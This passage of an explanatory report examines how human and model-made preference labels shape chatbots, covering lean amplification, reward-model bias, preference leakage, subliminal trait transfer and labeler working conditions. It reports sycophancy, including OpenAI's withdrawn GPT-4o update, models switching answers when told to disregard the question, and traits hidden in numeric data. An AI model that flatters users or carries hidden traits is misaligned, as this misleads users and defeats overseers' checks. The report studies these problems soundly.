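Liu and colleagues tested whether training on balanced labels removes a model's political lean, using 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of labels brought every version back to equal agreement with both sides. After DPO on balanced labels, most of the original lean remained, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of labels from the other side to reach balance.

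Some leans couldn't be reversed on training paths that included GRPO. When training went from SFT to DPO to GRPO, no mixture in the last stage restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. A likely reason is that GRPO compares each of the model's eight answers with the average of the eight. If the model picks the same option every time, the rewards barely differ, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

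Models with the same final lean also differed in how easily an instruction could override it. The researchers told some Democratic-leaning models to disregard the question and give the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of their Democratic answers, while those that had leaned Democratic from the start switched 14%. A developer who trains an existing model on new labels therefore needs to know how that model was trained, as well as how it answers now.

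### Flattery in human labels and trained models

Training can exaggerate patterns in ordinary preference data in the same way, even though the data doesn't divide into clear sides as a survey does. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a trained reward model.

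According to the paper, the features are nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. More importantly, the model favored the version with more of the feature while people slightly preferred the one with less, so a chatbot trained on the model's scores would move away from what people wanted. But the four reward models in the study all learned from the same data collection, so they are closer to one example of the problem than four.

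The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another of the features. After this training, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Conflicts fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. Conflicts over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the measure also counts a conflict when a model rejects flattery that most people prefer. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra training widened the difference.

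Other studies have also found that human labelers prefer answers that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found matching the user's views to be among the best predictors of which answer people chose in Anthropic's early preference data. People sometimes chose a convincingly written flattering answer over a correct one.

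But agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. A model graded how far each answer challenged or endorsed the user's claim, and also whether the claim deserved endorsement. On a test set of 299 answers, it matched the human majority on whether the agreement was inappropriate 92% of the time. The researchers then applied it to three collections of human preferences:

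| Data | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Agreement with false or unfounded claims is more worrying, and the collections differ on it. When users made invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited labelers in five countries to record diverse values. The questions and answers also differ, so the choice of labelers may explain only part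 of the gap.

A 59% preference for agreeable answers is small, but training on it with a β of 0.25 would raise their share from 50% to about 81% if the answers were otherwise equally good. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users.

A model judge can reward flattery too, so replacing the people with a model doesn't solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model with rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, and another with rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, the first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

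### Traces of the model that made the data

A model labeler can also pass on its own habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model is graded by a judge related to the model that produced its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other.

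The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average across the judges. Suppose GPT-4o picks the student it taught 60% of the time and Gemini picks that student 40% of the time. The student's average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. If the same holds for Gemini's student, the leakage score is 20%. Without ties, a score of 23.6% corresponds to each judge picking its own student about 62% of the time.

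| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is almost absent in the last pair, but this doesn't prove those judges were fair. The score compares judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same style.

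Leakage was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the student's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 8.9% when the judge was another model in the teacher's series and 2.8% when it was a model from a different series by the same company. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

The training method also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% when students learned to imitate the teacher's answers. It was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between answers written by other models and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Showing a student a few examples in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. So a model that only labels preference pairs seems to influence the student much less than one that writes the training text.

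The judges identified their own students' answers little better than chance, so asking a judge whether an answer came from its student won't reveal the problem. A small classifier trained for the purpose picked the correct teacher out of three 82.4% of the time. Much of the signal seems to come from style and formatting. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

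In subliminal learning, a stranger case, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined when it occurs in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was.

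Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The researchers then trained it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. When each conversation in training and testing began with Qwen's default standing instruction, the student named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers. With an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. But the effect depended on a cheap training method called LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights $W_0$ and learns only a small correction:

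$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction $BA$ can be, and α sets its strength. With the default instruction, the student named the wolf in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also generally required the same standing instruction in training and testing. When the student trained with the default instruction and was tested with none, the figure never rose above about 13%. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning, and a love of dolphins didn't pass to Qwen at any rank. These failures show that the effect doesn't reliably pass on a teacher's traits. The same limits may not apply in every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through OpenAI's own service, whose method isn't public.

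One experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to everyday labeling. They took pairs of Llama models with opposite leans and had each model answer 15,000 questions that didn't ask for an opinion, 5,000 each on common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers and gave the smaller models the survey questions.

Students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers for every training path, subject, pair of groups and student model the researchers compared. On covered questions, the students' agreement scores were only 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points apart, compared with an average of 62.8 points for their teachers. Some of this difference may have come from a habit of picking certain option numbers, since opposite teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1 on the common-sense questions. But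 the transfer also occurred with lettered options and written-out mathematics. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, so the transfer might disappear under full training, as it did for the wolf.

### Whose views a model labeler stands in for

When a model replaces a panel of people, its labels replace their opinions. Liu and colleagues took their survey questions from OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* in 2023. The dataset contains 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Researchers give a model the same questions and check which groups its answers resemble. In OpinionQA and similar tests, models reflected the opinions of some groups and countries more than others.

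Liu and colleagues ran a newer test of this kind on three finished chat models that they hadn't trained on any opinions. On 100 party questions, a model that sided equally with Democrats and Republicans would have an agreement score of 0.5. These are the distances from that score:

| Model | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.20 |
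| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.24 |

After reasoning, Llama sided with one party on about 73% of the questions where it matched either. The paper doesn't report which party. Reasoning made these leans stronger, although it had reduced amplification in the models trained on mixed labels. A team therefore can't assume a reasoning model will be a more neutral labeler.

These small models' leanings were also unstable. When the options were listed in reverse order, the models gave different answers on about half of the questions than they did under other versions of the prompt. A model like this doesn't consistently represent any group. Before using one to label opinions, a team should shuffle the options and check that the answers stay the same.

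### Spending a limited number of human labels

A team that can't afford human labels for everything could use them for the people whose preferences a model predicts badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for doing this. A model uses a profile of each person to predict which of two answers that person would prefer. The team then buys human labels for 20% of the comparisons and keeps the model's predictions for the rest.

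The method first rates how well the labels represent each person, by subtracting the average squared error of the predictions from 1. If the model gives 80% to the answer the person prefers, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If it gives 80% to the other answer, the error is 0.64. A human label reduces the error to zero. The value of buying one more label is roughly proportional to

$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

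where $s$ is the error that the label should remove, $w$ is the priority the team has given this person, and $U$ is the person's current rating. The number ρ sets how much the method favors people with low ratings. At ρ = 1 it doesn't favor them at all. At ρ = −5, a label for someone rated 0.7 is worth about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative label for someone rated 0.9.

Nobody knows $s$ before buying the label, so the method estimates it from the predictions of three stronger models. Suppose the small model gives one answer a 90% chance. If the stronger models give that answer 20% on average, the expected error is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9², or 0.65, and the comparison goes near the front of the queue. If they also give it 90%, the expected error is only 0.09. The method would then probably skip the comparison, even if all the models misjudge this person in the same way. Humans still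 need to label some randomly chosen comparisons to find such cases.

Ding and colleagues trained models on the resulting mixtures and measured how well they predicted preferences on new comparisons. With 20% human labels, the method recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of human labels would bring. The best rival method recovered 50–59%. Judging by the reported differences, the full improvement was only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

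The team also had to decide whom to favor. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people, with ρ at 1, raised the quality of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also directed more than a third of the human labels to them and made labels less accurate for the worst-represented people outside the group. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced that harm but also reduced the group's gain. After training, the choice of priorities made little difference. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings, no measure for people seen in training changed by more than 0.13 points.

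These training experiments used synthetic people and synthetic "human" labels. The favored group was a random tenth of the profiles, so its members didn't share a culture or an opinion that the model had failed to learn. The results support the method for choosing labels, but a real minority could be harder to learn because its members may share views that every model gets wrong. The researchers also tested the selection step on real survey answers from OpinionQA, but didn't train a model on them.

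### Averaging, keeping disagreement or writing rules

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer the blunt warfarin warning and 30% prefer a gentle one. The simplest approach is to average the labels, usually by taking the majority's choice. This removes random mistakes, but it also turns a real 70–30 difference in taste into 100–0 before training begins, and no training method can recover the minority's view.

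The alternative is to keep the split in the data. That isn't enough by itself, because training with a low β would still make the chatbot give the blunt answer almost every time. Even a chatbot that preserved the 70–30 split would give many users the style they dislike, unless it had some information about who was asking.

A chatbot that learns what each group prefers may also learn to tell each group what it wants to hear. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Developers could let the profile change the tone of the warfarin warning, but it mustn't change whether the warning appears.

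A third approach would rely less on preferences and more on written principles, as Constitutional AI did for harmlessness. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that people combine many considerations into a single choice when they pick the better of two answers. Agreement with the user still comes through in those choices because it is simple and correlates with apparent quality. The paper therefore concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, and proposes that developers instead state what a model must not do.

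The near-zero preference for agreement in Community Alignment counts against the claim that pairwise choices always carry this bias. A rule such as "never confirm a false medical claim" would still protect the warfarin user better than a vote would. But somebody still has to choose whether the rules should favor bluntness or gentleness, and the experiment with empathy rubrics shows that well-meant wording can encourage flattery too. In Coyne's terms, replacing votes with rules also shifts authority from the labelers to whoever writes the rules.

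Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that training on human preferences brings in biases that people don't notice in themselves, which is a problem for all three camps. They cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who had said the same things. Training on preferences had reduced the open bias but not the hidden one. They don't show that preference labels caused the hidden bias, which could come from the text that models are trained on first. But labelers who compare one pair of answers at a time would have trouble seeing it, whether they vote, record their disagreement or apply a rule. To find it, a team has to give the model the same content in both dialects and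 compare the results.

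## What developers, labelers and audits report

In the training experiments, the researchers knew where every label came from. Developers of commercial chatbots publish much less about where their labels come from. Their documents show that both people and models label the data, but rarely how much each group labels.

### Who labels and who writes the rules

At Anthropic, both people and models compare answers. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes workers on data platforms who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." In adversarial testing, people try to provoke bad behavior from a model.

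Claude's rules come from a constitution in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and responses and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material. The practice grew out of the company's earlier work on Constitutional AI. Anthropic also trains on user feedback, flagged conversations and chats that users have agreed to share.

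The card's sections on training data and crowd workers don't give the number of preference labels from each source, or explain what happens when a worker and Claude rank two answers differently. Based on these sections, people might supply most of the labels or only check a small sample.

OpenAI discloses a similar mixture in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act. The summary lists training data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialized models, including other companies' models. OpenAI and its vendors also created data, sometimes with experienced professionals who produced examples of office work. Other data comes from people's use of products such as ChatGPT, unless they opt out.

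The summary omits each source's share of the data and whether people or models choose between answers or grade them. The missing information about grading is a large gap because OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. The summary also doesn't name the specialized models. An outside evaluator would need those names to pick an unrelated judge, because Li and colleagues found that judges tend to favor models trained on text the judges generated.

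California also requires developers to describe their training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions. Anthropic's filing lists "human preference data" as a type of data, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, found almost nothing in it about where the company's data comes from. He considers the filings from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI about as vague, and Anthropic's possibly the best of the three. Skywork's paper on its reward model was more open, describing what its labelers saw, which tools they used and how fast they worked.

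Contractors have described part of Google's process. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, says that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge. It says that in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training could then grade the warfarin answers for clarity without knowing whether the warning was correct.

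Labelers may also follow rules that the developer didn't write. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the labeling company Surge AI, that listed websites for workers to use or avoid when helping to train Claude. Anthropic said it didn't know about the list. If that is true, some of the guidance behind Claude's labels came from a vendor and wasn't in Anthropic's published principles.

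### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI first trained its models on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

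A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the warfarin user again writes, "I'm sure a few ibuprofen are fine," and the chatbot can either correct or agree with this belief:

| | Correcting answer | Agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs count for 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

At 30%, training still favors the correction. Raising the weight of the thumbs signal further, to 40%, reverses the order, even though the main signal still scores the correction higher by the same margin. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

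OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will pass a test based on their ratings.

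Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call."

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before general release. OpenAI had promised changes to training and to the chatbot's standing instructions in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

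People supplied the evidence on both sides of this decision. Users reacted quickly to answers in their own conversations, while the testers spent a long time with the model and knew OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, which discourages flattery. The testers' doubts proved the better guide. But this is only one case, and OpenAI described it in hindsight without saying how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

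### From drawing boxes to writing rubrics

Routine labeling is shrinking fastest where labels have a standard form, such as boxes around cars in a street scene. *AI时代，数据标注员"仅会点鼠标"不够用了* (母, 2026), a newspaper article whose title means that knowing how to click a mouse is no longer enough for data labelers, describes the change in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. Sun Chao, who runs a data company in Xuzhou, told the newspaper that automated labeling can replace about 85% of human labor in mature fields such as driving and factory inspection.

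The article gives no data behind the 85%. Sun also says that machines can handle 80% of general labeling, but people may still check every label. In the article's example, a labeler who used to spend five minutes on an image now spends one minute correcting a machine's boxes, which is 80% less work, but still reviews every image. The labeler also sees the machine's suggestion first, and reviewers in experiments often accepted wrong suggestions.

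The effect on employment is clearer. One Xuzhou company that opened in 2025 had more than 100 employees at its peak and now has just over 20 full-time staff. But firms struggle to find labelers who know anatomy, surveying or engineering. One project paid 100 yuan (about $14) per labeled engineering drawing, while most labels now bring in less than 10 yuan. Monthly pay in the industry ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan.

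Wang Jin, a dean at Nantong University, told the newspaper that automatic labels still contain many errors in ambiguous scenes, ethical judgments, specialist details and rare dangers. That fits the experiments on rubrics and subjective preferences, but the article includes no error rates. Much of the article also covers images, laser scans and robot data, so it provides little evidence of how far models have replaced people in judging chatbot answers.

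In the United States, the startup Mercor recruits professionals to produce training data for AI companies. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $133 each. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), some of these contractors write rubrics that developers use to train and test models. The daily average is far below the $1,000 an hour in that headline, but it depends on how many hours people work, which can't be determined from either figure.

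Expert work can be unstable. In Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes typing rubrics into a database and waiting on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms." Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. If her seven projects ran one after another, they lasted less than two weeks each on average, which leaves little time to learn what a client means by a good answer.

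Mercor's contractors also work under strict nondisclosure agreements. These protect the developers' methods but make it hard for outsiders to learn how an expert wrote a rubric or whether anyone challenged it. The public therefore learns about working conditions mostly from workers who agree to talk.

### Short deadlines and unclear standards

The largest of these accounts is the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) report, released in September 2025. The researchers surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July of that year and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and earned a median of $15 an hour. Some rated search results or moderated content rather than working on chatbots.

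| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are the standards for staying in good standing clear? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you aren't trained for? | At least several times a week 46%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

The report's summary says that 87% "regularly" receive tasks they aren't trained for. That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never." The share who face the problem every week, 46%, is a better measure of how common it is.

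About 69% of respondents had jobs with an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even when the video was three hours long. Extra time was unpaid. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes similar complaints about tightening deadlines from ten people who trained Google's AI.

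Short deadlines can bias labels toward longer answers, as well as add random mistakes. Suppose labelers have time to compare 60% of answer pairs carefully and are right on 85% of those. On the other 40%, they pick the longer answer. They will be right 91% of the time when the longer answer is better, but only 51% of the time when the shorter one is.

Taking a majority vote of three such labelers makes the imbalance slightly worse. It raises accuracy to about 98% where the longer answer is better but leaves it at about 51% where the shorter one is. If both kinds of pair were equally common, the majority would be right on about three-quarters of them overall. A team that looked only at that figure would miss that its labels were almost worthless for teaching a chatbot to be brief.

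Time limits can also make a random audit underestimate a model's error rate if auditors skip the long items, where the model makes more mistakes. More than 60% of the survey's respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Suppose an audit draws 500 items, of which 100 are long. The model is wrong on 30 of the long items and 20 of the short ones, an error rate of 10%. If auditors skip half of the long items at random, they will find about 35 errors in 450 items, or 7.8%.

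A fact checker told the researchers that teams often issued instructions in a hurry and then revised them three or four times. If half the labels follow an early version and half a later one, the disagreements between them may look like differences of opinion. An Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise marked his answers down. Managers advised him to raise his average with more good scores instead of appealing. This gives labelers a reason to guess what the reviewer will approve, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

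TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* can't establish how common these conditions are across the industry. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks and told them that one aim was to help organizations "build worker power." People with complaints may have been more likely to take part, and nondisclosure agreements may have kept others away.

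No one checked the respondents' labels either, so the survey can't show how many errors the deadlines caused. The Skywork experiment offers some indirect evidence that working conditions matter. Its human labels helped far more when people had guidance and tools for looking things up, which a person with five minutes per task would hardly have had time to use.

### Labelers who use chatbots

Workers who are paid by the task and short of time also have a good reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. The researchers used keystroke records and a program that detects model-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. This was early evidence that a "human" dataset could contain a lot of model output. But writing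 a summary takes more effort than labeling, so the estimate doesn't apply to people who only choose between two answers.

According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate the outputs of AI models, and gave this as one reason for requiring contractors to install time-tracking software. Her statement confirms that this happens at a company that sells human expertise, but it includes no rate and covers only people who were caught. The software may not detect a contractor using a chatbot on a second device.

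Some projects, such as Skywork's, allow labelers to use chatbots, so using one isn't always cheating. But a label copied from a chatbot can spoil an audit just as a suggested label does, even if the chatbot and the audited model come from different companies. Teams therefore need to record which tools their labelers used, and labelers need to be able to report this without losing pay.

### How papers describe their human labels

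Researchers often leave out such details too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) audited 284 papers from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had people judge long model-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need to understand or repeat the work.

The median paper reported seven of these details. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study. Only five papers reported more than 13.

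| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of labelers | 77% |
| Instructions to labelers | About 50% |
| Agreement between labelers | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Removal of low-quality labels | 6% |

The missing instructions are especially damaging because agreement between labelers depends heavily on what they were told to do, as the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. Without the instructions, a reader can't tell from the agreement score whether labelers disagreed about the text or about the task.

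The typical human evaluation was also small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three labelers and 170 items, and none of the 284 papers had calculated in advance how many items it needed. If a model is right on 80% of 170 items, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 86%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious failure, but it can't reliably distinguish two good models that differ by a few points.

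The share of papers on long-form text that include human evaluation has also fallen. Based on counts from Mei and colleagues, it was about 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation still nearly doubled, from 446 to 872, because the field grew so quickly. These figures are approximate because a panel of three language models selected the papers, and when people checked 356 of its selections, 72 did not belong.

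About half of the papers that people read in full also used model judges. Some compared the judges with human labels, which makes the quality of those labels even more important. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how such papers described their human work. The only evidence that a judge can reliably grade thousands of answers may therefore be a vague description of labeling by three people.

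The audit has weaknesses. Its five coders trained for three weeks, but their agreement was measured on only five papers. The paper also gives two different results for yes-or-no questions. The methods section reports 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, while a sample description offered as a template reports 73% and 0.54. Either kappa is low enough that the individual percentages could be off. But the coders gave credit for any information about a detail, however thin, so the real gaps are probably larger than the table suggests.

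Poor reporting doesn't prove that the labels are poor. A team may have trained its labelers well and left that out to save space, and a procedure described in full may still be careless. To check the labels, new labelers would have to judge a sample of the same items blind, following the original instructions, which readers don't have for about half of the papers.
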